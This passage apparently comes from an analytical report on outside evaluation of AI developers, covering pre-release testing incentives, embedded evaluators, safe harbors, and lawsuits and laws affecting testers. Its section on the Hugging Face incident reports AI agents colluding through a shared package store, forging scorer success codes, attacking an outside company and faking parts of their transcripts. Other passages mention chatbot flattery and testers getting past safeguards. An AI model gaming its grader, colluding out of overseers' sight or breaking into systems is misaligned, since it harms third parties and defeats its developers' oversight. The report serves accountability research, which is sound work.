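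The companies made easy changes without much legal threat. OpenAI went back to a version it already had, and Google published a document. Hersey (2025), in *AI giants are shying from safety pledges and pushing voluntary model testing*, noted that no rulebook obliged developers to share their models for evaluation, so Google mainly risked embarrassment. Character.AI gave up the most, closing its main activity to an entire age group, but only after a year of lawsuits. Five cases can't establish a rule, but this pattern fits what happened to the pledges to pause, which would have been much harder to keep and which four companies weakened despite the scorecards.

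Specific demands seem to help, as Birhane and colleagues found for older audits. A company can meet a demand to withdraw an update within days, whereas a demand to protect minors leaves room for half measures, such as Character.AI's first attempt. Yet a specific demand isn't enough, since the lawmakers' request that Google name its testers failed even though Google could have met it in one sentence.

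The case that publication caused the change is strongest for Meta's new rules. The public didn't know about the old ones until Reuters published them, and the company admitted within about two weeks that they were inadequate. The case is next strongest for the withdrawal of the ChatGPT update, though there the exposure came from ordinary users. Publicity clearly mattered for Grok too, but the company seemed ready to dismiss the press until governments got involved. Google's critics can claim credit for the mention of outside testers and perhaps for the model card appearing earlier. The courts did the most to bring about the Character.AI ban, and the deaths and lawsuits were the main reason for the news coverage.

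### Remembered cases and forgotten ones

Google is also an example of a finding that brought no visible change. PauseAI complained in June 2025 that none of Google's reports named the outside testers or said whether governments were involved, and the 60 members of Parliament repeated the complaint in August. When Gemini 3 Pro came out in November, the newsletter thezvi still complained that readers couldn't tell who had tested the model. Naming the testers may have been embarrassing, or they may have wanted to stay anonymous, but the model card did not identify them despite pressure from the press and the lawmakers.

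Pressure on one company also had little effect on the others. While *Fortune* was criticizing Google, OpenAI said it planned no safety report for GPT-4.1 because it didn't consider it a frontier model. OpenAI's embarrassment over ChatGPT's flattery doesn't seem to have improved Gemini either. *The Granularity Gap* (2026) tested three generations of Gemini and found that they had not become more resistant to social manipulation, and that one was worse than its predecessor. A partial remedy was easy to apply, since a single direct instruction to the model cut its average flattery score from 2.21 to 1.16.

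Cases in which a developer did nothing after public criticism are easy to overlook, because newspapers rarely report them. A collection of only the cases in which developers changed course therefore makes publicity look more powerful than it is. Suppose outside groups publish 200 critical findings in a year, and a developer has a 5 percent chance of announcing a relevant safety change in any month, whether or not anyone has criticized it. We would then expect such changes to follow ten of the findings within a month by coincidence. If changes followed 18 of them, publication would probably have caused some of the changes, but a reader of the 18 stories still couldn't tell which.

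Detailed evidence about a particular case can help show whether publication caused the change. Coincidence is a poor explanation for OpenAI withdrawing an update within three days, or for Meta disowning rules that Reuters had just published. But even if publication caused all five changes, they wouldn't show how often publication leads to change. To measure that, a researcher would have to list a year's published findings before knowing their outcomes, then follow up every one. Birhane and colleagues came closer to this with their survey of academic audits.

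Relying on memorable cases can also make outside testing look weaker than it is, because it leaves out faults that were fixed without publicity. An evaluator may report a fault privately, and the developer may fix it before anyone publishes. A developer may also quietly correct its own chatbot after reading bad press about a rival's. A follow-up study would miss these fixes too, unless developers opened their records.

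## Why developers accept or resist testing before release

Some of the faults that developers fix quietly are found before a model's release, when outsiders can test the model only with the developer's permission. A developer that allows this may learn of a dangerous fault in time to fix it, but also risks being embarrassed by people it doesn't control. For years most of these arrangements were informal or confidential. By the end of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI had both agreed to let outside researchers work inside their companies, on terms that differ considerably.

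### What a public test can't reach

Testing a chatbot before release can catch faults before they hurt anyone, and it can use versions of the model that the public never gets. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), outside groups that tested GPT-5 for dangerous knowledge of biology and hacking tried it both with and without its safeguards. OpenAI also showed several groups the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers. That reasoning may be the only evidence a tester has that a model is deliberately doing badly on a test.

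Testers cannot settle other questions from a model's answers. They need the training records to learn whether training accidentally rewarded bad behavior, and the company's logs to learn whether a model has misbehaved while the company's own staff were using it. Brundage and colleagues add that outsiders can rarely tell from public information the exact conditions of a company's tests, or whether the company softened or withheld bad results. They propose "frontier AI auditing," in which outside experts with secure access to unpublished information check the whole company, including the models it uses only internally.

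### Inside the Hugging Face attack

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. In the test, called ExploitGym, each agent had to exploit a given software weakness, but some of the tasks were unintentionally impossible. OpenAI invited Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, another non-profit, to examine what the agents had done.

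*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes how agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate noticed one another through a shared store of software packages. They turned the store into a message board, where about 1,200 of them posted more than 70,000 messages and files. Many wanted to trick the program that scored the test. Within hours they had worked out how to generate the codes that proved success, but they believed the scorer would also read their transcripts and reject a code obtained the wrong way. As far as the investigators know, OpenAI had never built such a check. About 700 agents joined the attack on Hugging Face, apparently to learn how the scorer worked.

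No test of the ChatGPT app could have uncovered this, because one of the models was for internal use only and the evidence was in the message board and in about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and reasoning. In roughly 7 percent of the transcripts that the investigators evaluated, agents had faked small parts of the record by running a different command from the one shown.

The investigators depended on OpenAI throughout. OpenAI set the questions and the dates they covered, and it excluded earlier incidents, its own investigation and its planned fixes. It first offered two days on site. After the investigators pointed out gaps in the data, it invited them back twice, for a total of six days, and gave them a fuller set of transcripts. It could redact any non-public information except the general terms of the work. It also limited the public report to 30 verbatim excerpts of the agents'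 reasoning, although the private version had more than 100. The investigators said that, except where noted in the report, OpenAI had redacted nothing important to their conclusions.

To read 1,300 transcripts in six days, three people would each have had to read about 72 a day, and every transcript was extremely long. According to Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026), the investigators therefore gave most of the reading to AI models, mainly GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack. They didn't notice the model lying in its analysis, but they weren't confident that they would have caught it if it had.

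METR took no payment, though it used about $400,000 of free API credits. It was still not fully independent, because an evaluator that works by invitation has a reason to stay on good terms with developers. Wijk and colleagues admit in a footnote that METR relies on good relations with companies, and that they worried about discouraging developers from inviting outsiders to investigate serious incidents. They say this affected judgment calls while they were drafting the report and negotiating redactions, but they stand by their conclusions.

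### What a developer stands to gain and lose

A developer that invites testers in takes a risk, but it also has good reasons to do so. One is that a tester may find a fault before an attacker does. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government body, got early access to ChatGPT Agent, a product that carries out tasks on a computer. CAISI later found two security weaknesses in the released version. Under some conditions, a skilled attacker could have used them to take control of the agent's session and impersonate the user on other websites.

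Outsiders can also improve a company's own tests. Before OpenAI released gpt-oss, which anyone can download and retrain, it estimated how dangerous a malicious user could make the model. Few outsiders had the computing facilities to repeat this work, so OpenAI asked outsiders to review its methods instead, and changed its procedure in response. Customers also trust a favorable outside report more than the company's own. And a company that voluntarily allows outside testing can tell legislators that they don't need to require it.

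Developers may resist testing because it can delay a release. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the testing organization Apollo Research, warned in Mint's *The AI researchers pushing computers to launch nightmare scenarios* that companies without hard constraints could easily persuade themselves to cut tests short to keep up with rivals. Outside testing also takes up employees' time. Anthropic once said that working with METR had required "significant science and engineering support." Testers might also leak a product's features, release date or trade secrets. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, a Reuters story, reports that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what reviewers could publish in order to protect trade secrets.

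Developers may resist testing because a published fault brings bad press and can help anyone who sues. In November 2026 California sued OpenAI, and the state's attorney general called the Hugging Face attack one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control," according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. The suit didn't depend on METR's report, since OpenAI had already disclosed the attack, but a cautious lawyer will assume that any such report could end up in court.

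In an invented example, a developer deciding whether to accept a test would gain 5 from a clean report and lose 30 from a published fault, and the test has a 20 percent chance of finding a fault. Accepting is then worth 0.8 × 5 − 0.2 × 30 = −2 on average. If the developer loses nothing by refusing, it refuses, although the test would probably have found no fault.

If the fault stays confidential, the developer still has to delay the release and make repairs, but it avoids bad publicity. Suppose this reduces the loss from a fault to 10. Accepting the test is then worth +2. Alternatively, customers or a government could punish refusal. If the penalty is 3, the developer is better off accepting even the published test, because accepting is worth −2 and refusing is worth −3.

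| Terms | Value of accepting | Value of refusing | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faults published | −2 | 0 | Refuse |
| Faults confidential | +2 | 0 | Accept |
| Faults published, penalty for refusing | −2 | −3 | Accept |

The choice also depends on how good the developer thinks its model is. If faults are published and refusing carries no penalty, accepting is worthwhile only when the chance of a fault is below about 14 percent (5/35). The developers most willing to accept public testing are therefore those that expect a good result, so outsiders see too few results for the worst models. The penalty of 3 for refusing raises the limit to about 23 percent (8/35). Confidentiality raises it to about 33 percent, which is why an evaluator that cares more about fixing faults than publicizing them may agree to secrecy. But then nobody outside can check whether the developer fixed what the evaluator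 found.

A developer also has more reason to accept testing before release if it expects CCDH or a newspaper to test the released chatbot and find its faults anyway. Suppose a fault that nobody catches before release has a 50 percent chance of coming out later, and the developer then loses 40 because the fault has harmed users. The expected loss from refusing is now 0.2 × 0.5 × 40 = 4, so a published test before release is the better choice if it reliably catches the fault.

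### Why buried reports spoil the clean ones

Developers are more willing to accept tests if the results are confidential, but if they can withhold bad results, the good results they release are less believable. Suppose one model in five has a serious fault, and any one tester misses it half the time. If a single tester always publishes its results, a clean report lowers the chance of a fault from 20 percent to about 11 percent (0.1/0.9).

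Suppose the company hires three testers, who work independently, and publishes one clean report if it gets any. A faulty model will get at least one clean report 87.5 percent of the time. A reader who sees the clean report and knows how the company chose it should put the chance of a fault at 18 percent (0.175/0.975), only slightly below the initial 20 percent. If all three testers had to publish and all three reports were clean, the chance would be only 3 percent.

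Secrecy also hurts a company with nothing to hide, because readers can't tell it from a company that withheld two reports. In theory, readers could treat missing reports as a bad sign, as in the unraveling argument, but only if they knew that the tests had taken place. The contract excerpts that OpenAI published in 2025 make the agreement's own terms confidential. If readers become so suspicious that a clean report is worth only 2 to the developer, a confidential test yields 0.8 × 2 − 0.2 × 10 = −0.4, and the developer no longer has a reason of its own to take part.

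One solution is to announce every test in advance and publish every result, but only after the company has had time to fix any fault. If a fault does the company 15 units of harm once fixed, instead of 30, accepting the test has a net value of +1. A clean report also remains informative.

### From pledges to agreements

Developers' early promises about testing were vague. In July 2023 seven companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, promised the White House that independent experts would take part in testing their models before release. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, a larger group promised to assess severe risks before release and to consider outside evaluations where appropriate. Neither pledge named an evaluator or set a minimum time for testing.

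Early testing was also informal. The team that later became METR tested GPT-4 before its release in 2023, but said it couldn't judge the model's dangers reliably without having the final version and doing further training of its own. *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, a forum post, quotes METR describing its early work with Anthropic and OpenAI as informal pilots. METR wanted formal arrangements with commitments on access but didn't yet have them.

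Government institutes made the practice more formal. In 2024 the US AI Safety Institute, which later became CAISI, signed voluntary agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI to test their models before and after release. It ran its first joint test with its British counterpart on an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet. According to FedScoop's *Anthropic model subject of first joint evaluation*, the testers got past the safeguards and obtained answers that the model should have withheld. The agreements allowed them to publish this unfavorable result, but customers learned of it only in November 2024, about four weeks after the model's release.

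By 2025 testers were getting the right versions of a model, but not always enough time to test them. In the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025), OpenAI said it had given early versions of its o3 model and the final launch candidates to METR, Apollo Research, Pattern Labs and the two government institutes. But TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test* reported METR's statement that it had relatively little time to test o3 and o4-mini, and that more effort would probably have shown higher scores. OpenAI denied compromising on safety.

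The contract excerpts that OpenAI has published required testers to get its written approval before publishing, and treated anything they found with an unreleased model as OpenAI's confidential information. OpenAI says it reviews publications for confidentiality and accuracy, but the excerpts don't limit it to those grounds. It offers to pay all its outside assessors, though some decline payment, and says payment never depends on the results. That protects a tester's fee for the current job, but a company can still choose not to hire the tester again.

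Two METR projects in the first half of 2026 suggest that an evaluator can work with developers and still criticize them. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's report on the risks of its models and found that it did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because it used a survey about the use of Anthropic's model that METR thought provided little evidence about the overall risk. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), companies gave METR their most capable internal models and a wide range of non-public information, then approved what it could disclose. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, the companies were Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and the report documented 44 incidents in which AI agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions.

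### Evaluators with desks

After the Hugging Face attack, occasional tests no longer seemed enough. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies. OpenAI's Sam Altman promised to do the same, with "employee-like access." Later that month Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, agreeing to independent assessments of their safety controls. The Accord is voluntary, though President Trump called it "morally binding," according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says three employees fired for mishandling ‘sensitive’ info*.

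Under an accord of this kind, a company can still legally refuse testing, but one that signed and then kept every evaluator out would look worse than one that had never signed. OpenAI cited the Accord when it announced its evaluators, which suggests that the commitment had some influence.

Anthropic announced the terms of METR's access on October 15. Six METR employees received company laptops, office space and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic also encouraged its staff to share information with them as they would with colleagues, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access*. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings, but it can require narrow redactions, which METR can publicly dispute without revealing the redacted content.

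METR is the only evaluator with this much access. Anthropic plans three tiers of evaluators. Those in the lowest tier do narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Anthropic can therefore withhold their findings, which makes reports that find no problems hard to believe. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, is in this tier and is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic says it would consider giving SecureBio more access and freedom to publish after the review. Evaluators in the middle tier will get more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions.

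OpenAI announced agreements with four organizations on November 16. Its post on this first phase of embedded assessments, which Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes at length, gives each a different task:

- Apollo Research will study whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice. It will check four claims, for example that training didn't reward such behavior.
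- METR will look for misbehavior that OpenAI's tests missed in its largest training run of a particular kind, reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results. It also plans a second assessment, of OpenAI's monitoring.
- Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's tests of how models behave after training.
- Goodfire will analyze the inner workings of models, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, though it will also publish some of what it learns.

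The table compares the terms of the Hugging Face investigation with those of two later arrangements.

| | METR at OpenAI, August | METR at Anthropic, October | Apollo at OpenAI, November |
|---|---|---|---|
| People and time | Three people, six days | Six people, continuing access | Six people, four months |
| Main limits on access | Questions and dates set by OpenAI | No customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture | Agreed claims, models and periods, and staff selected by OpenAI |
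| Redaction | Any non-public information | Narrow categories, which METR can dispute publicly | Confidential information, including evidence for a finding |

Apollo's terms have some protections against abuse. According to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, OpenAI can withhold material for technical, security or intellectual property reasons, but not merely because it might be unfavorable. Apollo can also explain how redactions affect its conclusions. But if OpenAI redacts the evidence for a finding, readers will have to trust Apollo, much as they had to trust GAO about the attack plans it didn't publish.

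### How far inside is inside?

Critics quickly compared OpenAI's terms with Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that the assessments' scopes were very narrow, that only two of the four organizations seemed free to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal messages. According to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), she suggested that an employee who could talk only to approved colleagues would hardly feel like one. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) noted that OpenAI had set different terms for each assessor and, in a footnote to its post, had described METR's assessment as "less expansive" than the one METR had proposed.

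OpenAI replied that there are no standards yet for embedded evaluations, that it expects to deepen these relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to other employees. Lama Ahmad, one of its managers, said the assessors were getting deep access to some of the company's most sensitive tools and models. Both descriptions can be accurate. METR can set its own priorities within the chosen training run and examine successive versions of the model, which no public tester could do, but it can't decide to investigate anything outside that run. Mowshowitz takes roughly this view. He welcomes the program because nobody had forced OpenAI to adopt it, but concludes that it falls short of the promise.

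Brundage and colleagues judge such arrangements by four levels of assurance. At the first, which they called the peak of current practice in January 2026, evaluators rely heavily on what the company tells them. At the second, evaluators see more non-public information and look at the company as a whole. At the fourth, which isn't yet feasible, they could rule out serious deception by the company. The paper recommends the second level as a near-term goal for the leading developers. METR's access at Anthropic seems closest to that level, while Apollo's narrower assignment seems closer to the first. Employees of METR, Apollo and Transluce helped write the paper, so some of the people recommending deeper audits would also carry them out.

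### Three dismissals

Embedded evaluators learn a lot from employees, so a dispute over three dismissals at OpenAI is directly relevant to whether embedding evaluators can work. On October 1, OpenAI said it had fired three people for mishandling sensitive information outside its procedures. The three were safety researchers Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR during the Hugging Face investigation.

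The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) gives the fired researchers' accounts. Korbak said OpenAI told him it was firing him for how he had communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing. He wrote that "talking to METR was my job" and believed the real reason was his warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think. Balesni said OpenAI had accused him of talking too much to outside safety organizations, and he denied leaking intellectual property. In a letter to OpenAI's safety committees and advisers, the researchers said he had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing material, according to Scripps News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*.

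In a statement reproduced in full in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, OpenAI said the dismissals had nothing to do with raising safety concerns. It said an investigation found a significant breach of trust "beyond what's outlined in the letter," but gave no details because it generally keeps employment matters private. It also promised to finish its contracts with outside assessors.

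Outsiders can't tell which account is right. A company has a legitimate interest in controlling who shares its secrets, and an employee who works with evaluators all day has many chances to overstep. But as Wang said, the dismissals could discourage employees from talking to evaluators whichever account is true, because those who remain don't know exactly what their colleagues did wrong.

The researchers feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals to pull back from outside evaluation. OpenAI still signed the four agreements six weeks later, but Apollo's agreement tightly restricts its conversations with employees. If an employee who isn't on the approved list approaches Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive discussion. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently, though it can say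 when OpenAI has declined to confirm something. The publication rule guards against rumor and honest mistakes, but an employee with a complaint about OpenAI may well keep quiet. METR had proposed private interviews with staff, which would be a better way to hear such complaints.

### Small teams and business ties

Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs argued in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that even with full access, six people can't read everything a large AI company produces. Anthropic had compared METR's team to the government examiners who work permanently inside large banks. Krell replied that banks get whole teams of examiners, with decades of established practice behind them, and that whatever METR has no time to read will go unreviewed. John Strand, who owns another security company, was much more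 enthusiastic and hoped Anthropic's arrangement with METR would become standard.

A small team can do more if it picks its own sample. If METR read 60 randomly chosen records of agents at work and found no serious misbehavior, it could be fairly confident that the true rate was below about 5 percent (3/60). It could not conclude this if Anthropic had picked the records. Sampling is less useful for rare disasters, since an escape attempt that happens once in 10,000 runs would almost certainly not appear among the 60. To find those, the evaluators would have to rely on automated searches and face the same problem METR had at OpenAI, which was having to trust one AI model to report on others.

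Business ties are another weakness of embedded evaluation. Anthropic named the consulting company Accenture as its first embedded evaluator, with Accenture's AI business, Faculty, leading the work. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that the two companies already run a joint business group, that each expects to invest at least $1 billion in AI safety over five years, and that Anthropic will pay Accenture directly for the work. Some evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess. Goodfire's position at OpenAI raises a similar problem because its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers, which Mowshowitz thought looked a lot like contract work.

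Anthropic acknowledges that the industry hasn't settled how to fund evaluators, and it has discussed pilots with non-profits that would use their own money. METR refuses payment for risk assessments, although it accepts free access and computing credits. But few organizations can afford to work this way, and a large company such as Accenture can supply far more people than a non-profit. Brundage and colleagues recommend that evaluators disclose their financial ties, that people wait before moving between evaluators and developers, and that all developers use standard terms so that none can shop around for a lenient evaluator. Developers could also pay evaluators from a common pool without waiting for a law, as in the trial with environmental auditors, provided that somebody else assigned the evaluators.

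## Contracts and laws that block, protect or require outside testing

Embedded evaluators work under agreements they negotiated. Anyone else who tests a chatbot has usually accepted its terms of service, which are also a contract and often forbid what a tester wants to do. A researcher who asks ChatGPT for help with a weapon, to see whether the safeguards hold, breaks the same rule as someone who wants the weapon. The company can close the researcher's account and might sue.

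In 2024 Shayne Longpre and 22 colleagues compared the rules of seven AI companies. Their paper was the basis for the safe-harbor proposal that the Knight First Amendment Institute published. The table gives some of their findings.

| Company | Protected safety testing | Explained its enforcement to users | Offered an appeal | Had suspended researchers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Partly | No | Yes | Yes |
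| Cohere | Partly | No | No | None known |
| Google | No | Yes | No | None known |
| Meta | No | No | No | None known |
| Anthropic | No | No | No | Yes |
| Inflection | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Midjourney | No | No | Yes | Yes |

Several of these companies protected people who looked for ordinary security holes, such as a way into someone else's account, but not researchers who got a chatbot to produce hate speech. Meta and Anthropic also kept "final and sole discretion" over who was acting in good faith. Cohere allowed stress tests but made no explicit legal promise. OpenAI extended its protection to research on model safety after reading a draft of the paper, a small but well-documented case of outside criticism changing a developer's policy.

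Midjourney, which makes an image generator, suspended the most researchers. One was the artist Reid Southen, a co-author of Longpre and colleagues' paper, who had shown that the product reproduced copyrighted pictures. Such suspensions come without refunds, and Longpre and colleagues say the cost quickly reaches hundreds of dollars. They also say suspensions led some researchers to choose milder attacks than they would have liked, or to show their findings only to close contacts.

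These accounts come from informal conversations among people who had decided to do the research anyway, so they can't show how many others gave up. Large organizations evidently didn't give up, since CCDH, NewsGuard and GAO all tested chatbots without the developers' permission. The one account suspension GAO reported came after its testing had ended. A suspension would do much more harm to a doctoral student whose other projects depend on the same account.

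Lawsuits are less likely but more expensive. The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act lets a company sue someone who uses its computers without authorization, and a section of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act prohibits getting around technical locks. It is unclear whether a cleverly worded prompt counts as either. OpenAI has already described *The New York Times*'s probing of its models as hacking, and cited it as one reason to dismiss the newspaper's copyright suit.

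### Two kinds of safe harbor

Longpre and colleagues asked companies to offer researchers a legal and a technical safe harbor. Under the legal one, a company promises not to sue people for good-faith research and agrees to let someone else decide what good faith means. Under the technical one, it promises not to penalize researchers' accounts and to restore any it closes by mistake. In return, researchers must report flaws promptly, stay away from other people's data, and keep dangerous details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days.

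An obvious worry for companies is that criminals would call themselves researchers. The paper answers this well for the legal promise, because the protection depends on what a person did, which a court can examine afterwards. Claiming to be a researcher wouldn't protect somebody who used a chatbot to plan a robbery or who never reported the flaw. The promise also can't cover crimes. Producing sexual images of children is a crime in many places whatever the tester's motives, so anyone who wants to test Grok for that fault needs the government to grant protection.

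The technical promise is harder to keep, because a company has to decide about an account long before any court does. Suppose a company suspends 1,000 accounts for asking about weapons, and ten of them belong to researchers. Its appeals staff restore nine of those ten, but they also mistakenly restore 5 percent of the others. That is about 50 bad accounts, more than five for every researcher restored. Longpre and colleagues therefore suggest that universities or non-profits approve researchers in advance and give them access that the company can trace. This avoids most of the problem if the company doesn't choose only friendly universities to do the approving.

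The broadest promise now shared by several large developers is in the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed the whole code, xAI signed only its chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign. Under that chapter, signatories give some independent evaluators free access to their most capable models and promise not to retaliate legally or technically against them for testing the models or publishing the findings. Evaluators must follow the company's disclosure policy, which normally can't delay publication by more than 30 business days.

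That is close to what Longpre and colleagues wanted, but it covers fewer people. The company chooses among applicants using criteria it has published, and the chapter concerns large-scale dangers such as biological weapons and loss of control over AI, so a consumer group testing a chatbot's advice about fever medicine would have to rely on the ordinary terms of service.

### Where to send a flaw

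Testers who are protected from retaliation still need somewhere to report the flaws they find. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre et al., 2025) proposes a system for reporting AI flaws, modeled on those used in computer security. Testers would fill in a standard report that identifies the system and explains how to reproduce the flaw. Developers would accept reports about every kind of flaw, including bad advice, and promise not to punish the people who send them. A coordinating center would pass each report to everyone it concerns.

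The last part matters because chatbots share models and weaknesses. If the consumer group in our example reports its 60 bad replies only to Fennel's developer, a hospital whose app runs on Fennel's model and a rival whose chatbot makes the same mistake may never hear of them. With a center, the group would write only one report. Developers could receive a flood of poor reports, as software companies sometimes do, and someone would have to pay for the center. But the center would keep a dated record of what each developer knew. Outsiders could use it to check whether developers fix faults reported privately, which is hardly possible now.

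### X sues its critic

Musk's X Corp. sued CCDH in July 2023 over its reports on hate speech and misinformation. X argued that CCDH had used "flawed methodologies" to spread misleading narratives, according to Axios' *X's lawsuit against hate speech watchdog group tossed by judge* (2024). X also argued that CCDH had broken contracts and violated the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act when collecting its data. X said losing advertisers had cost it at least tens of millions of dollars. CCDH denied the claims and called the suit retaliation.

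In March 2024 Judge Charles Breyer dismissed X's lawsuit against the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH) under a California law against suits meant to silence critics. The Los Angeles Times' *Judge dismisses Elon Musk’s lawsuit against anti-hate watchdog on free-speech grounds* (2024) quotes his conclusion that the case was "about punishing the defendants for their speech." He pointed out that X had not sued for defamation. A defamation suit would have let CCDH's lawyers examine X's internal messages about the content on its platform. By suing over contracts and data, X could complain about harm to its reputation without having to prove that the reports were false. A chatbot developer could use its terms of service to sue evaluators in the same way.

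X appealed. At a hearing on September 30, 2026, judges on the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, seemed skeptical (Atkins, 2026, *9th Circ. Judges Doubt X's Claims Against Anti-Hate Group*). One doubted that anyone could be liable for publishing true information. CCDH has won every ruling that matters so far, but it was still in court more than three years after X sued. It reported $4.2 million in revenue in one recent year, and losing a claim for tens of millions would probably have shut it down. A smaller group might reasonably decide not to publish, especially in a state without a law like California's.

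### The visa cases

In May 2025 the US State Department announced that it would restrict visas for foreigners it considered responsible for censoring Americans. That December it named five people, including CCDH's chief executive, Imran Ahmed, who is British. Secretary of State Marco Rubio accused the group of "egregious acts of extraterritorial censorship," and an undersecretary called Ahmed a key collaborator in a Biden administration effort to turn the government against its citizens, according to the Jewish Telegraphic Agency's *He researches antisemitism for a living* (2026). Because Ahmed is a permanent resident and had no visa to lose, he faced detention and deportation instead, and he quickly got a court order against both.

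In court, the government's lawyer argued that the policy punished actions, not speech, because it targeted people who had worked for or with foreign governments. Radsch (2026), in *Dispatch from the Coalition for Independent Technology Research v. Rubio*, reports that the judge, James Boasberg, seemed skeptical. Radsch belongs to the coalition that sued, but Boasberg did suspend the policy in July, finding that it probably discriminated against one viewpoint. Tagliasacchi and Snyder (2026), in *Trump Cannot Use Immigration Law to Silence Technology Researchers*, report that some noncitizen researchers had by then narrowed or stopped their work for fear of deportation. Both writers had worked at the institute that represented the coalition, but the court also accepted that the policy had concretely harmed the coalition.

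*US judge dismisses suit by British anti-disinformation activist against deporting him* (Singh and Raymond, 2026) reports that Judge Loretta Preska dismissed Ahmed's own lawsuit on September 8. She wrote that he "very well may have valid causes of action," but that a recent appeal ruling left her without jurisdiction to hear them. She kept the order against detaining him in place for the time being, and CCDH asked her to extend it.

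Ahmed says the government is punishing him for work that held Musk and other technology executives accountable. In *We will not be silenced* (Sarah K, 2026), CCDH's response to the ruling, he cites the group's estimate that Grok generated three million sexualized images in 11 days. CCDH published that research after the State Department had acted, so it can't have been the reason. The government's stated complaint concerned social media and foreign censorship, and nobody has shown that a chatbot test prompted it. CCDH also kept publishing its research, including a March 2026 test of ten chatbots. But researchers who are not citizens have learned that publishing can put their right to live in the United States at risk, and no promise from an AI company can protect them from that.

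### What the states require

Other laws help testers by making developers disclose more, and a few require developers to accept outside scrutiny. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies mainly to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train the very largest models. Each must publish a plan for preventing catastrophes, including how it uses outside assessors. Whenever it releases a new model of this kind, it must also publish a report that includes how far outside assessors were involved, though it could comply by reporting that none were.

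SB 53 still makes scorecards more reliable. The Future of Life Institute has to take companies' reports on trust, but California now forbids developers to make materially false statements about catastrophic risk. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. A risk counts as catastrophic only if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage, so dangerous advice given to one parent at a time doesn't qualify.

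New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027 and places much the same requirements on large developers as California's law. Like that law, it does not require outside testing. Developers will have to report serious safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days for most incidents in California. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

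Illinois goes further with SB 315, which will require annual independent audits from 2028. Developers will no longer have the option, described in the last section, of refusing an evaluation they expect to go badly. But if the developer picks and pays the auditor, the auditor may be too friendly to the company, a problem Raji and colleagues warned about. The public will also learn little if the auditor's detailed findings stay with the company.

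Two California bills address AI auditors. AB 1405 would require them to enroll with the state and give the public a way to report their misconduct, but it would not require any developer to hire one. SB 813, as its sponsor first proposed it in 2025, would have let the attorney general approve private organizations to certify AI models. Certification would have been voluntary, and would have given developers a defense against some injury lawsuits. In the invented example of a developer deciding whether to accept a published test, that defense would make a clean report more valuable. If the report's value rose from 5 to 8, accepting the test would be worth 0.8 × 8 − 0.2 × 30 = +0.4 instead of −2, and the developer would agree. However, people injured by a certified model would find it harder to win in court.

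Developers may also be able to defeat disclosure laws on free-speech grounds. In 2024 the Ninth Circuit sided with X against a California law that made social networks report how they moderated content. xAI is now challenging another California law that requires developers to publish information about their training data. The judges appeared skeptical of xAI's case in November 2026 and cited recent decisions that had upheld disclosure laws on drug prices and climate change, according to Atkins (2026), in *9th Circ. Doubts XAI's Challenge To Calif.'s AI Disclosure Law*. A law that asks for facts seems less vulnerable to these challenges than one that makes a company state opinions on a disputed subject, but a safety test involves some fact and some opinion.

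### Outside evaluation in Europe

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to evaluate them and reduce serious risks. One way to comply is to follow the code of practice. Its signatories agree to have qualified independent outsiders evaluate each such model, in addition to running their own tests.

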